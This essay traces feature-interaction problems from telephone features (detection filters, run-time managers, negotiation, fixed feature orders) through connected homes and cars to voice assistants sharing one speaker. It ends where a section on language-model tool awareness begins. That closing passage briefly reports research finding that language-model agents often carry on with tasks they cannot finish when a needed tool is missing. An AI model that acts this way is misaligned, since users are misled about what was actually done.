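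The 38 features of the first intelligent-network standard form 703 pairs and about 275 billion combinations. Felty and Namjoshi's tool took 20 minutes to check an average-sized pair. At that rate, checking all the pairs would take about ten days and checking all the combinations about ten million years, even if a large group took no longer than a pair. So most methods checked pairs, which could miss an interaction that appears only when three features are present. According to Fantechi (2017), participants in the contest distinguished such "true" three-way interactions from those caused by just two of the features, and whether true ones exist became a research question.

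Even pairs were too many for a slow analysis, so engineers began with a filter, a cheap check that discards the combinations unlikely to interact. Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005), in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, reduce each feature to a few short lists. For call forwarding on busy, they are roughly these:

- Preconditions: B subscribes to the feature, has chosen C and is busy.
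- Trigger: A calls B.
- Results: the exchange redirects A to C, which counts as a call from A to C.
- Constraints: A, B and C are different people.

The filter then checks for two features with the same trigger and different results, or for a feature whose result triggers another with a contradictory effect. The second rule detects the screening case without exploring any states, because forwarding produces a call from A to C, which A's screening feature is meant to block.

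For nine features from the telephone company Mitel, the filter reported 43 suspected conflicts. In 22 of them, one feature triggered the other. Gorse and colleagues then generated test calls for the six features that already had a detailed specification, and found no real interactions among those six, because Mitel's designers had already dealt with them. The reports still identified decisions that somebody had to make. For example, a line might have one forwarding number for all calls and another for calls when it is busy, and in Mitel's design the first always took precedence. Gorse and colleagues suggest that a designer might accept this but discourage customers from subscribing to both features.

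A filter can also discard a real interaction, and the slower analysis won't catch the mistake because it never examines the discarded pairs. To judge how much this matters, engineers would need to know which interactions occur in working systems and how many features they involve, but as late as 2013 they largely didn't know. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, by Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which researchers need data on real interactions to design better detection methods, but need better detection methods to collect the data. Mature software is also a biased sample, because its developers have already removed many of the interactions that caused trouble.

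Apel and colleagues took their first data from four programs and measured a different kind of interaction in each. In the Linux kernel, which had more than 9,000 features, some blocks of code depended on 34 features at once. Interactions visible from outside, such as faults in the GCC compiler or changes in the speed of the Apache web server, rarely involved many features but sometimes involved more than two. Apel and colleagues don't claim that these results generalise, but the results make it hard to assume that checking pairs of features is enough.

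### New features that change the old service

The test itself has a problem that faster computers don't solve. It assumes that features add to a fixed description of the basic service, but they usually change the basic service. On an ordinary line, anyone who calls while b is talking hears a busy tone. If an engineer has recorded this as a property of the basic service, call waiting violates it by working as intended.

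Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never cancels a conclusion that already followed. Adding a feature is not monotonic. For example, call waiting cancels the rule that a caller to a busy line hears a busy tone. Velthuijsen first described the problem in these terms and proposed using logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Most researchers kept ordinary logic and worked around the problem.

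Calder and colleagues single out Robert Hall's foreground/background models as notable. The foreground contains the behaviour that a feature is meant to provide, and the background contains the rest of the behaviour in its description. For a feature that displays callers' numbers, the foreground is the number on the screen. The background may include the busy tone, because the engineer needed to describe a complete telephone. A tool that didn't separate the two would report a conflict between number display and call waiting over what happens on a busy line. Hall's distinction lets the tool recognise that call waiting's foreground conflicts only with number display's background, and drop the report. Hall could then add features that changed the basic service and rule out many such false alarms. An engineer still has to decide what belongs in the foreground, and a feature may depend on background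 behaviour that nobody thought important.

### Results about a model

These methods check a description of the telephone system, and the description may be wrong. Du Bousquet reports a case where Lesar proved a property that was false. The team had restricted the simulated users too much, so the calls that would have broken the property couldn't occur in the model. Lesar's output didn't reveal this, and du Bousquet concluded that nobody should accept a proof from Lesar without also running the model to see whether it behaves realistically. If a description doesn't state what a feature leaves unchanged, a tool can't infer that those things stay the same, and if it includes too many design decisions, the tool reports conflicts that another design would avoid.

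Calder and colleagues found in 2002 that researchers had published about four papers on formal methods for every one on methods that work while the network runs, but that most formal case studies were small and looked for known interactions. One exception was Holzmann and Smith's use of the model checker SPIN on parts of Lucent's PathStar access server. The clearest benefit may have come before any checking, when writing a formal description forced engineers to settle points they had left vague, such as whether screening applies to the number dialled or the person reached.

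All of these methods also need the descriptions of both features in one place. That was reasonable while one company ran the exchange. As telephone markets opened to competition, Calder and colleagues expected providers to keep the details of their services private and to release new services so often that nobody could list them all. They concluded that the only usable methods for services from different providers would be those that work at run time and need no detailed knowledge of the services.

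## Resolving conflicts while the system runs, 1993 to 2013

A run-time method deals with a conflict when the features meet on a live call, so it can work even when rival providers keep their designs secret, as Calder and colleagues expected they would. Old features also caused trouble. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) describes exchange software that had grown for decades and had unreliable documentation and fragile code. An operator might have to combine a new feature whose design was secret with an old one whose design nobody could reconstruct.

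Internet telephony also removed the central operator. Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000) point out in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* that no central body designs the services or settles conflicts between them, and customers can write services themselves. In one of their examples, a customer doesn't want the phone to ring while she is asleep but also wants a wake-up call at 7:30. Some conflicts are deliberate, such as when a telemarketer keeps changing the identity he calls from to get past call blocking.

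### Managers with tables and recordings

Most run-time methods add a feature manager, a program that sits between the features and the telephones and can hold back messages between them. The intelligent-network standard included a basic one, which mainly stopped multiple features from being active in the same part of a call. This prevents conflicts but also rules out harmless combinations.

More permissive managers used tables prepared in advance. Homayoon and Singh's manager (1988) looks up the relation between two features and the state of the first before it lets the second start. Cain's manager (1992) passes an event only to features that its tables list as compatible. Somebody has to fill in these tables, and a table of pairs soon becomes very large as features are added. In *Ordering Features by Category*, Zimmer and Atlee (2012) collected 352 telephone features, which form 61,776 pairs.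 Rival firms would also have to supply the information for their own features.

Tsang and Magill avoided the tables by recording what each feature does. They ran a feature alone on a closed test network, stored its "signature" of behaviour, and let the manager on the live network use these recordings to detect and resolve interactions. This requires a working copy of the feature but not its design. The method also works with old exchange software, because engineers can record the whole exchange as if it were one more feature. But a recording covers only the settings in which it was made, and Reiff-Marganiec objects that it can't include features at the other end of a call.

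### Trying out the possible outcomes

Marples and Magill's manager, from 1998, needs neither tables nor recordings. It treats a conflict as possible whenever more than one feature responds to an event, and it tries out the responses before any of them reaches a telephone. Each feature runs inside a "cocoon", a layer of software that passes messages in and out and can return the feature to an earlier state. Suppose a second call arrives for b, who is already talking and has both call waiting and forwarding to c:

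1. The manager tells every cocoon to start a transaction. Each cocoon copies its feature so that it can go back later.
2. The manager passes the event to all the features. Call waiting responds with a tone for b, and forwarding responds by sending the call to c. The manager holds both responses.
3. It feeds the tone to copies of the features, in case the tone triggers one of them, and does the same with any further responses until there are none. The resulting sequence of messages is one possible outcome.
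4. It rolls the features back and repeats the exercise with the forwarding response.
5. The outcomes now form a tree with one branch for each. Once an operator or a rule has selected a branch, the manager commits it by sending its messages to the telephones and leaving the features in the matching states.

Step 3 is useful even when only one feature responds at first. When A calls B and B's call forwarding responds with a call to C, feeding that response back should trigger A's call screening. The manager could then detect the conflict between screening and forwarding, the best known in the field, before C's phone rang.

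To do that, the manager must have access to both A's and B's features. It had this access on Desk, Marples and colleagues' test system, where every message passed through one point, as in an office's private exchange. In a public network, each exchange controls only its own part of a call. Reiff-Marganiec shows the difference with a loop in which A forwards to B and B forwards to A. A single manager finds the loop while trying out the outcomes. With separate managers, the first commits the forwarding to B before the second starts, so the loop appears in neither manager's tree.

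Accounts differ on how the manager picked a branch. Calder and colleagues describe a simple precedence scheme. Reiff-Marganiec also mentions precedence, but in his detailed description the network's operator chooses a branch by hand the first time an interaction appears, and the manager stores and reuses that choice. In both accounts, the manager could find a conflict between two features it had no information about, but the preference between them had to come from outside the manager.

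The tree can also grow quickly, and the system has to build it while somebody is waiting for a call to connect. If three features each run as an uninterrupted block, there are 15 ways to run one, two or all of them in some order. With five features there are 325, and many more if their messages can interleave.

The method also misses conflicts where one feature hides an event from another. The second feature never responds, and the manager can't distinguish this from a feature that had nothing to do. Nor does the method catch cases where the system works but the result surprises somebody. Suppose A calls B, B's line forwards to C, and C's do-not-disturb feature plays a message. A never asked for C, but both features have worked and the call is in a valid state.

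### Rules for features nobody has analysed

Reiff-Marganiec worked on the Hybrid Feature Interaction Project, which aimed to replace the operator's choice with rules prepared offline. Researchers first build a formal model of example features whose designs they know. They then search it for outcomes that would be bad regardless of which features caused them, such as a spoken announcement and a busy tone playing at the same time. A rule against such an outcome refers only to messages, so it also applies to a competitor's feature that nobody has analysed.

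At run time, the manager builds the tree as before, discards the branches that break a rule, and favours the remaining branches that satisfy the most features. Priorities can narrow the choice further. Counting features is crude because a feature that keeps a child from calling a forbidden number counts as much as one that changes the ringtone, unless somebody gives it a higher priority.

The method requires fairly little of competitors. They can keep their designs secret, but their messages must have agreed meanings, and the manager must be able to intercept, delay and block those messages. Calder and colleagues thought that hybrids might bring the greatest gains, with formal analysis supplying guidelines such as "a service that sends message x is likely to interact with one that sends message u". However, they could cite only two published examples of work on hybrids, and one was the project's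 own.

### Negotiation and scores

A manager chooses among whatever responses the features give. Griffeth and Velthuijsen (1994) wanted features to be able to change their responses. They represented the parties to a call with negotiating agents, which were programs with explicit goals, not language models. One agent makes a proposal, another can answer with a counter-proposal, and they continue until they all accept a goal or the attempt fails.

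In *Policies*, Reiff-Marganiec lists three ways to arrange this. In direct negotiation, the agents exchange proposals among themselves. In indirect negotiation, which Griffeth and Velthuijsen concentrated on, a separate negotiator runs the exchange and can suggest solutions from past cases. In arbitration, the agents hand their scripts to an arbitrator, which is solely responsible for finding a solution.

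Suppose a caller hides her number and the person she is calling refuses calls without one. Her agent could offer her name instead. If his agent accepts, she keeps her number private and he knows who is calling, whereas a precedence rule could only have chosen whose preference to override. But someone has to tell the agents that a name can stand in for a number. Calder and colleagues note more generally that negotiation still depends on knowing in advance when goals interfere. The features also need to communicate, and the telephone network gave them few ways to do so.

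A blackboard is a shared data space where agents post events and proposals for other agents to read or change. Buhr and colleagues used one in 1998, and the telephone company Mitel adopted the technique in its MediaPath product. In that system, each action had a fixed priority, and the action with the highest priority won. *Policies for Feature Interaction Resolution* (Amer, Karmouch and colleagues, 2000) replaced the fixed priorities with scores from 0 to 100 for how desirable an action is at the moment.

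Amer and colleagues give the example of a customer who has call waiting and an answering machine and doesn't want her long-distance calls interrupted. A new local call has an importance of 60, and a new long-distance call has an importance of 90. Once a call is in progress, its importance drops to nine-tenths of its original value. The score for the answering machine equals the importance of the current call, and the score for the call-waiting tone equals the importance of the new one. Amer and colleagues work through the first two rows below, and the other two follow from the same rules.

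| Call in progress | New call | Answering machine | Call-waiting tone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance | Local | 81 | 60 | The machine answers |
| Long-distance | Long-distance | 81 | 90 | The customer hears a tone |
| Local | Local | 54 | 60 | The customer hears a tone |
| Local | Long-distance | 54 | 90 | The customer hears a tone |

In the second row, one long-distance call interrupts another, which the customer did not want. Changing the factor from 0.9 to 1.1 would protect the first call, which would score 99 against the new call's 90. But it would also stop one local call from interrupting another, by 66 to 60, and she never asked for that. The scores let a customer adjust the system without programming it, but she could easily set them wrongly and not find out until a call interrupted her.

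Scores can also settle conflicts between people. A is setting up a conference call with B and C and objects to any forwarding, with a strength of 80. B, who is unavailable, forwards calls to an answering machine with a score of only 10. An arbitrator that gives everyone equal weight subtracts the objection from the proposal:

10 − 80 = −70

Doing nothing always scores 0, so the system doesn't forward the call and A gets a busy signal. C is also unavailable but has left a report for a secretary to read to the conference, and gives forwarding a score of 95 for A's calls:

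95 − 80 = 15

This is above 0, so the call goes to the secretary over A's objection. The result seems sensible, but it depends on A and C using the numbers honestly and in the same way. If rival firms set the scores, each would have a reason to give its own feature 100.

Lennox and Schulzrinne suggested including the caller's purpose in the call request, for example that the call is for a human and shouldn't go to a machine. This would have let A rule out B's answering machine without objecting to C's secretary. It wouldn't help when people want opposite things.

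### Putting the features in a fixed order

Jackson and Zave's Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) reduces the need to choose between responses during a call. It arranges features in a chain, with the caller's features first, then the network, then the features of the person called. During call setup, the request travels along the chain and adds one feature at a time. Each feature can pass a signal on, change it or stop it. A signal always reaches one feature before another, so two features never compete to respond first.

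The outcome now depends on the order in which features receive a call. In Zimmer and Atlee's example, a customer has Return Call, which records incoming numbers so that she can ring back, and a voicemail feature that takes every call when she doesn't want to be disturbed. If a call reaches Return Call first, she gets both the number and a message. If it reaches voicemail first, Return Call never receives it and doesn't record the number.

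Ten features have more than three million possible orders, and for 352 features the number has over 700 digits. Zimmer and Atlee therefore sorted their 352 features into 14 categories, such as blocking, redirecting and billing, and had a program rank the possible orders of the categories by scoring them against principles of good behaviour. *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2005) had already set out several of these principles for 35 features. For example, the system must verify a user's identity before that user's other features can act, and it must record the bill for each leg of a call. Blocking features must check full numbers, so that nobody can use a nickname to get a forbidden call through.

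Zimmer and Atlee believe that only a human expert can choose the order of features within a category. Two redirecting features with different destinations have such similar aims that no general principle determines which should come first. The ranking therefore resolves conflicts between features that seemed unrelated, but a person must still resolve the obvious conflicts.

A fixed order applies the designers' preferences to everyone. The 2005 order puts features that hand calls to a delegate, such as a secretary or voicemail, ahead of those that record callers' numbers. The designers reasoned that someone who has delegated a call doesn't need to return it. As a result, a customer who sends every call to voicemail can't also get a list of callers' numbers. The order also hides all information about blocked calls from the person who blocked them. Most people probably prefer that, but someone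 being harassed may want a record of the attempts.

The order also settles the screening case in favour of forwarding, because the caller's features come before those of the person called. The principles cover the features of one address at a time, and none of them requires A's screening to check C's number after B forwards the call. B pays for the extra leg to C, but the call still reaches a number that a parent may have set up the screening to block.

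DFC does better on the case of Alice, Bob and Carol, where the right destination depended on why each person was forwarding calls. Zimmer and Atlee recommend splitting call forwarding into two features, one that follows a person to another phone and one that hands the call to somebody else. The forwarding settings, which were identical before, would then record whether Alice was borrowing Bob's desk or having him take her calls as her secretary. The system would still need a rule for using that record.

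This approach requires features built as modules for the architecture and someone with the authority to set their order. AT&T could meet both conditions on its own network. Zave's 2010 evaluation drew on 12 years of experience and two major telecommunication systems in service, according to the project's page, *Distributed Feature Composition*. This is stronger evidence of practical use than there is for most of the managers and negotiators, but it doesn't show that competitors would accept an order that one of them chose.

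### What it costs to drop the call

Calder and colleagues found no conclusive study of run-time methods in industrial use. The only industrial implementations appeared to be MediaPath and the Touring Machine, which hosted Griffeth and Velthuijsen's negotiators, and nobody had published a conclusive result for the negotiators. Most feature managers were academic prototypes, and Desk was the closest to a real system. Calder and colleagues guessed that industry had made little use of run-time methods because engineers had managed to deal with the conflicts of the time during design, and because changing the network had been too expensive.

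When run-time methods detected a conflict, many ended the call. Calder and colleagues defend this choice because a single call costs little and losing one annoys a few people at most. They add that a more sophisticated algorithm might take too long, and its resolution might confuse customers anyway.

This argument works well for ordinary telephone calls, because a call that never connects changes almost nothing and the caller can dial again. It is weaker for emergency calls, and weaker still for actions like sending a letter, paying a bill or unlocking a door. If a travel service cancels an old booking and a conflict then stops it from making the new one, dropping the task leaves the traveller with no booking. Even stopping before anything has happened isn't always safe. If two assistants conflict over Mara's request to stop her alarm and the phone drops the request, the alarm rings. Amer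 and colleagues score doing nothing as 0 whatever the consequences, so their scores have the same limitation.

Rollback doesn't solve this, because it can restore only what the system controls. Reiff-Marganiec assumes that features have no side effects beyond changing a few known variables, such as whether a line is busy. Marples and Magill's manager can safely try out a forwarded call because it holds back the message that would make C's phone ring. If a feature contacted an outside company directly during the trial, returning the feature to its earlier state wouldn't recall the message. To use the method for irreversible actions, engineers would have to build features that propose an action and carry it out only after the manager commits it.

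### Conflicts in houses and cars

By 2002, researchers were studying conflicts between services from independent companies that could control household appliances over a network. Calder and colleagues describe two ways such services can conflict. They may control the same appliance, or their appliances may affect each other. If two services send different settings to one heater, a manager that receives all the heater's commands can treat them much as it would two telephone features. In the second kind of conflict, one service might open a window for fresh air while another turns up the heating because the room is getting colder. These commands go to different devices and are connected only by the room's temperature. A manager that compared messages would not detect the conflict unless it also had a description of the house.

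In a well-known example of a conflict between features, a thief hits the front of a parked car and all its doors unlock. The safety feature treats the blow as a crash and unlocks the doors so that passengers can get out and paramedics can get in. This overrides the security feature, which is meant to keep the doors locked. Giving safety priority over security is reasonable, but here it lets the thief in. A better rule would depend on whether anyone is in the car.

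A carmaker could test for this, since it decides which features go into the car. Calder and colleagues expected carmakers to lose that advantage once cars were connected to the internet and outside services could affect them. Standard interfaces wouldn't be enough, because they fix the form of a command but not its effects, and descriptions of the effects are complex and hard to write. It was also unclear whether conflicts between different companies' services should be resolved by the companies, their suppliers, the network's operator or even the customer. Calder and colleagues expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to be the main influences on that decision.

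## Voice assistants sharing one speaker, 2019 to 2023

A smart speaker waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and sends the words that follow to a voice assistant's servers. A household that wanted two assistants generally bought two speakers. In September 2019, more than 30 companies set out to change this through the Voice Interoperability Initiative. They wanted one device to offer several assistants at once, so that users could call on any of them by name for any request. Amazon, which led the market, founded the initiative and wrote most of its rules.

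### Who joined

In Amazon's announcement (2019), the companies promised assistants that would work alongside others without weakening privacy or security, and devices that would respond to several wake words. They also promised to do research and to develop technology that would make such devices cheaper. Extra wake words take up memory and raise development costs, so chip makers such as Intel and Qualcomm mattered. Other members made devices, and some had their own assistants, including Microsoft's Cortana and Orange's Djingo.

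GeekWire reported at the time that Apple, Google and Samsung were absent from the Voice Interoperability Initiative. Google said it had only just heard about the initiative and needed to review the details. The initiative had 77 members by September 2020 (Rubenson, 2020, *Voice Interoperability Initiative Welcomes Facebook, Garmin and Xiaomi*) and later more than 90, according to Amazon's *Member Highlights*. None of the three companies is on Amazon's list, although Samsung's appliance division demonstrated a refrigerator with both Alexa and Samsung's own assistant, Bixby.

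Rubenson's post also introduced the first version of the Multi-Agent Design Guide, which Amazon wrote using feedback from members. It contains recommendations for device makers on how customers choose an assistant, how assistants behave together, and privacy and security.

### Wake words and the arbitrator

Amazon's guide *Customer Choice and Agent Invocation* sets a basic rule that customers should be able to call any assistant on the device at any time, with two exceptions. While one assistant is sending a customer's words to its servers, the device should ignore other wake words, so that "Agent 1, tell me about Agent 2" doesn't also wake Agent 2. And an assistant shouldn't be able to wake another by speaking the other's name through the loudspeaker. Once an assistant starts replying, the customer should be able to interrupt it with any other assistant's wake word.

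A program called an arbitrator can enforce such rules. Amazon included one in its software kit for cars in December 2022, after working with Panasonic Automotive to run Alexa alongside Apple's Siri. Amazon's *Arbitrator Module* and Amazon's *How Alexa Auto SDK 4.2 makes supporting multiple voice assistants simple* (2023) describe roughly this sequence:

1. Each assistant registers with the arbitrator, which receives rules about interruptions.
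2. When the car detects a wake word, the matching assistant asks the arbitrator for permission to start a conversation.
3. If no other assistant is active, the arbitrator grants it.
4. If another is active, the arbitrator applies the rules and either refuses the newcomer or lets it interrupt.
5. The active assistant keeps the arbitrator informed of its state, and when it finishes, another conversation can begin.

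The car kit doesn't follow the guide on interruptions by default. Unless the carmaker changes the setting, only the speaking assistant's own wake word can interrupt it. Amazon notes that carmakers can use this restriction to meet Apple's requirements for Siri. A driver who wants to interrupt Alexa and talk to Siri may therefore have to press a button.

If the driver's iPhone uses a language that the car doesn't support, the car can't recognise Siri's wake word. Instead, it passes any speech lasting at least 300 milliseconds to the phone, which checks for the wake word before sending anything to Apple's servers.

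The arbitrator is a simple kind of feature manager. It controls which assistant may use the microphone and loudspeaker, but it doesn't check whether that assistant can do what the customer wants. Customers have to know which assistant to name, so Amazon's *Baseline Guidance Summary* recommends making it easy for them to find out what each one is for.

Other arbitrators choose an assistant based on what the user asks for. The car-software company Cerence introduced one in 2020, and *Cerence Introduces Cognitive Arbitrator* (2020) quotes an industry analyst who expected it to reduce the mental load on drivers. Amazon's Alexa Custom Assistant, which lets carmakers build their own assistant on Alexa's technology, does something similar. *Why Amazon Believes There Can Be Many Winners in Voice Technology* (Garnett, 2021) gives the example of a driver who asks Alexa to roll down a window. The request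 goes to the carmaker's assistant, while a request to that assistant for an audiobook goes to Alexa. Such routing is easier to arrange when both assistants run on one company's technology than when rivals would have to describe their products to each other.

### An alarm that one assistant can't find

Naming an assistant is awkward when the customer didn't start the activity. Amazon's *Human Interface Design* describes someone who sets an alarm and leaves the room. Another person comes in, hears it and asks an assistant to stop it. According to the guide, any compatible assistant should be able to do so, and none should reply that no alarm is set.

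The following example is an illustration of how that reply could come about, and doesn't describe any product's code. Assistants A and B share a speaker but keep separate records of the alarms they set. This is a reasonable assumption, since Amazon's *Alerts 1.0* has Alexa rely on its own software on the device for the status of alerts. In the notation used earlier for telephone features, the short words are:

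- ask: somebody asks B to stop the alarm.
- ring: an alarm is sounding on the speaker.
- stop: the alarm stops in response.
- deny: B says that no alarm is sounding.
- rec: B's own record shows a sounding alarm.

B's property is that, whenever somebody asks it to stop an alarm, it either stops the alarm or says truthfully that none is sounding. If we treat the request and the response as one moment, this is:

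φB = G(ask ⇒ (stop ∨ (deny ∧ ¬ring)))

A has the same property, φA, for requests made to A. B's program follows two rules:

G((ask ∧ rec) ⇒ stop)

G((ask ∧ ¬rec) ⇒ deny)

When B is alone on the speaker, B has set every alarm that can ring there, so we can also assume:

G(ring ⇒ rec)

If somebody asks B to stop the alarm and B's record lists a sounding alarm, B stops it under the first rule. If the record lists none, then by assumption nothing is ringing, so B's denial is true. φB holds in both cases, and the same argument works for A on its own.

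If A and B share one speaker, with their programs unchanged, a user may ask B to stop an alarm that A set. B's record is empty, so the second rule makes B say that no alarm is sounding, even though A's alarm is still ringing. This violates φB, so the pair fails the satisfaction test that engineers used for telephone features.

The assumption that failed is G(ring ⇒ rec), which is about the speaker as much as about B. B's maker may never have written it down, because it was true on every speaker where B was the only assistant. A model checker would find the fault in three events (A sets an alarm, the alarm rings, somebody asks B), but only if its model includes A.

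One repair is for both assistants to enter their alarms in a shared record and consult it. Then ring ⇒ rec is true again and the proof works as before. But B must also be able to stop an alarm that A set. If B can only read the record, it can tell the person that an alarm is ringing and that B can't stop it. This answer is honest and more useful than a denial, but it still violates φB.

A universal device command needs less information. This is a command that any compatible assistant should be able to carry out, whichever assistant started the activity. The speaker plays every alarm, so it can keep track of a single fact, s, meaning that an alarm is sounding and can be stopped. It passes s to whichever assistant the customer calls and accepts an instruction to stop from any of them. B's rules now use s instead of rec, and the assumption becomes:

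G(ring ⇒ s)

The speaker's maker can guarantee this without knowing how A or B works, and adding a third assistant wouldn't change that. When B stops A's alarm, A's record still has to be updated, or A will go on treating the alarm as active.

Amazon recommends that assistants on the same device share only the information needed to carry out a request. When a customer asks a second assistant to stop a timer, that assistant should learn only that a stoppable timer is sounding, not how long the timer was or who set it. It shouldn't use the information for anything else, and a command to one assistant shouldn't bypass another's security checks. Amazon's *MAX Toolkit*, software for devices with several assistants, follows the same approach. The assistants never call each other directly, and universal commands go through a shared library on the device.

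The recommended commands cover timers, alarms and reminders that are already sounding. Customers should also be able to change the volume through any assistant, which each assistant can implement separately. None of this would help Mara, who woke twenty minutes before her alarm. B could satisfy φB by truthfully saying that nothing was sounding, but the alarm would still wake her household. A device maker could add a command for alarms that haven't gone off yet, but the device would then have to give B more information about what Mara had asked A to do.

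### Handing over a request

For requests that an assistant can't carry out, the guide recommends agent transfer. If Mara asks A to change the television channel and only B can do it, the transfer goes like this:

1. A determines that it can't fulfil the request.
2. A has information that B, on the same device, probably can.
3. A summons B. One of them announces the change with a phrase such as "Alexa can help with that", so that Mara knows which assistant she is talking to.
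4. B starts listening, and Mara repeats her request without using B's wake word.

According to Amazon, no data or context passes between the assistants. A's maker doesn't send B's maker a recording of Mara, and B interprets her words for itself, so a misunderstanding by A doesn't affect B. However, Mara has to ask twice. Anderson (2022), in *Sharing Space in Conversational AI*, considers a longer task, a holiday for which one assistant books the flight, another the restaurant and a third the insurance. Repeating the same details to each would be tedious, but if the assistants share them, customers may worry about where their details go.

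Agent transfer is harder to get right than a universal command because A needs accurate information about both itself and B. If A accepts a request it can't handle, it never summons B. If it refuses one it can handle, it sends Mara elsewhere unnecessarily. If it wrongly believes B can help, she asks twice and gets two refusals. Because no context passes between them, B can't tell that A has already refused the request and might even send Mara back to A, in which case she would presumably soon give up.

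Each assistant also needs current information about every other, so two assistants need two descriptions and five need twenty. According to Amazon's *Change Log*, the December 2022 version of its car kit added support for multiple assistants and disabled Alexa's timers, alarms and reminders, though Amazon doesn't connect the two changes. If a carmaker's assistant had an entry saying that Alexa sets alarms, the update would have made that entry wrong.

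An assistant's abilities can differ between devices even without an update. In a German support thread, *Magenta Smart Speaker läßt sich keiner Alexa Gruppe zuordnen*, the owner of a Deutsche Telekom speaker with Alexa could see it in Alexa's device list but couldn't add it to a speaker group. Amazon referred the owner to Telekom. Another customer, who had since bought one of Amazon's own speakers, was annoyed that they couldn't play music on both together. Another assistant offering to transfer such a request to Alexa would have needed information about Alexa's abilities on that particular speaker.

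### What customers could buy

Deutsche Telekom's speaker went on sale in September 2019. Its own assistant, which responded to "Hallo Magenta", controlled the company's television, smart-home and telephone services. The second assistant was Alexa, which Telekom said it included to give customers a wider range of applications. When a customer used Alexa, the ring of light on the speaker changed from magenta to blue, according to Weidenbrück's *Smart Speaker your voice makes everything easier*. The German magazine connect gave the speaker 78 points out of 100 in May 2020 and praised the fast switching between assistants, according to the retailer Galaxus's page *Telekom Smart Speaker*.

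This division of work was common. In Amazon's *Multi-Agent Products*, a Garmin navigation device has its own voice control for directions and Alexa for music, and an Acer laptop has Cortana for meetings and work email and Alexa for shopping and the smart home. Customers can usually guess which assistant to name, but the choice is harder on the French operator SFR's television box, where both assistants can play music.

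Sonos, which makes home speakers, found Alexa and Google Assistant more difficult to combine because both are general assistants. An article on its technical blog describes two speakers playing as a group, one with each assistant. A man asks Google Assistant for classic rock, and the group plays it from YouTube Music. A woman then asks Alexa what is playing. Alexa can answer because Sonos tracks the current song, the queue and the volume, and shares this information with both assistants. When she asks Alexa to skip the song, Sonos moves to the next one in the same YouTube Music queue without involving Google Assistant. Later the man uses Google Assistant to turn down the speaker that runs Alexa.

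This is a shared record in a working product, and it allows much more than a command to stop. It contains more information than the guide recommends sharing, because Alexa receives the name of a song that somebody requested through Google Assistant. The record covers only music, and Sonos could build it because every playback command passed through Sonos's system.

Sonos didn't offer Alexa and Google Assistant together on a single speaker. Its *Responses for the Record* (2020), written for a committee of the US Congress, claims that Sonos had invented a way to do this, that Amazon and Google had both tried to suppress it, and that only Google still objected. What Hi-Fi?'s *Sonos claims Google is stopping multiple voice assistants working* reports that Google's agreement with device makers requires its assistant to be the only general-purpose one in operation. Google didn't deny this. Sonos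 had its own disputes with Google, which gave it an interest in making the complaint, but its later products fit its account. Sonos's own assistant can share a speaker with Alexa, but the set-up instructions require a different speaker for Google Assistant.

By July 2022, according to *10 Minutes on Alexa’s New Multi-Assistant Model with Voicebot’s Bret Kinsella* (2022), there had been no progress for two years on new products that ran Alexa and another assistant simultaneously, and Facebook was about to discontinue Portal, one of the existing ones. This may slightly overstate the lack of progress, since Garnett's 2021 list includes LG's televisions from that year. Amazon announced universal commands and agent transfers for Alexa in July 2022.

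The combination that Sonos had wanted arrived in August 2023, on three JBL speakers made by Harman. Customers could call Alexa or Google Assistant at any time and use either to stop music, timers, reminders and alarms that the other had started. Amazon's *Showcasing the benefits of multi-assistant experiences* (2023) reports that people in the trials liked this. Some couldn't always remember which assistant they had used, and others had been out of the room when someone else made the request. The guide had anticipated both situations three years earlier. Amazon gives no figures, though, and was promoting the product.

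Two months earlier, Deutsche Telekom had ended voice control on its speaker. After an automatic update on 30 June 2023, the device worked only as a Bluetooth loudspeaker. In *Ihr Smart Speaker wird nicht mehr unterstützt*, Deutsche Telekom told customers that they would need an Amazon Echo if they still wanted to control their smart homes by voice.

### Why a company would help a rival's assistant

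Anderson points out that customers may benefit from a choice of assistants, but that companies have less reason to offer that choice. When a request goes to a rival, the company loses a chance to steer the speaker's owner towards its own shop, search engine or music service. Sonos made a similar argument to Congress. If a speaker allows only one assistant at a time and switching takes several manual steps, most owners will probably keep the default. The European Commission's *Commission publishes final report* (2022), on its inquiry into connected consumer devices, also raised concerns about exclusivity and interoperability.

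Amazon answered that the market had room for many assistants. Garnett argues that customers should be able to use whichever service has the abilities they want, and that this benefits everyone. In its article on the JBL speakers, Amazon adds that a device with more assistants attracts more customers, who then use it more, and that a second assistant can attract people whose language the first doesn't support.

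This answer is convincing for device makers. Harman could sell speakers to people who preferred either assistant, and Telekom got music, news and thousands of other functions it would have struggled to build. The answer also works for a company whose assistant does a few specialised things, but it is less convincing for two general assistants that can both answer most requests. Amazon had its own reason to favour sharing, because most products in the initiative combined Alexa with a weaker or more specialised assistant. Google's participation in 2023 shows that a company with a strong general assistant could come to accept the arrangement, at least on another company's speaker.

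The incentives also differ between the two mechanisms. A company loses almost nothing by letting a customer stop a rival's alarm, and refusing would make its own assistant look broken. Agent transfer requires the company to admit a weakness and hand the customer to a competitor. Amazon's account of the JBL speakers describes universal commands and a way to keep the assistants from talking over each other, but no transfers. The transfer demonstrations Amazon lists came from smaller partners, such as the maker of the Temi home robot.

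The initiative doesn't seem to have formally ended. In August 2026, the main item on Amazon's *Voice Interoperability Initiative* page was still the JBL launch of 2023. Others continued to work on the problem, including Gosmar, Dahl and Coin in *Conversational AI Multi-Agent Interoperability* (2024). They belong to a separate Linux Foundation project that develops open interfaces between assistants.

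Customers could still struggle to learn which assistants a speaker had. In September 2026, users in the support thread *Beam Ultra does not have Alexa or Google voice control* (2026) quoted Sonos's own pages as they argued over whether a new Sonos soundbar would run Alexa. One part of the product guide listed only Sonos's assistant and another explained how to add Alexa, while a set-up article mentioned only that the newer Alexa+ would not be ready at launch.

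## What language models know about the tools they hold, 2024 to 2026

Agent transfer between voice assistants begins when one assistant recognizes that it can't do what the customer asked. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well language models recognize this, usually by removing a tool that a task needs and checking whether the agent stops. Most of these tests give a single agent a short, accurate tool list, which is much easier to handle than a shared phone. Even so, agents often carry on with tasks they can't finish.

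### How an agent can be wrong about a list it has read

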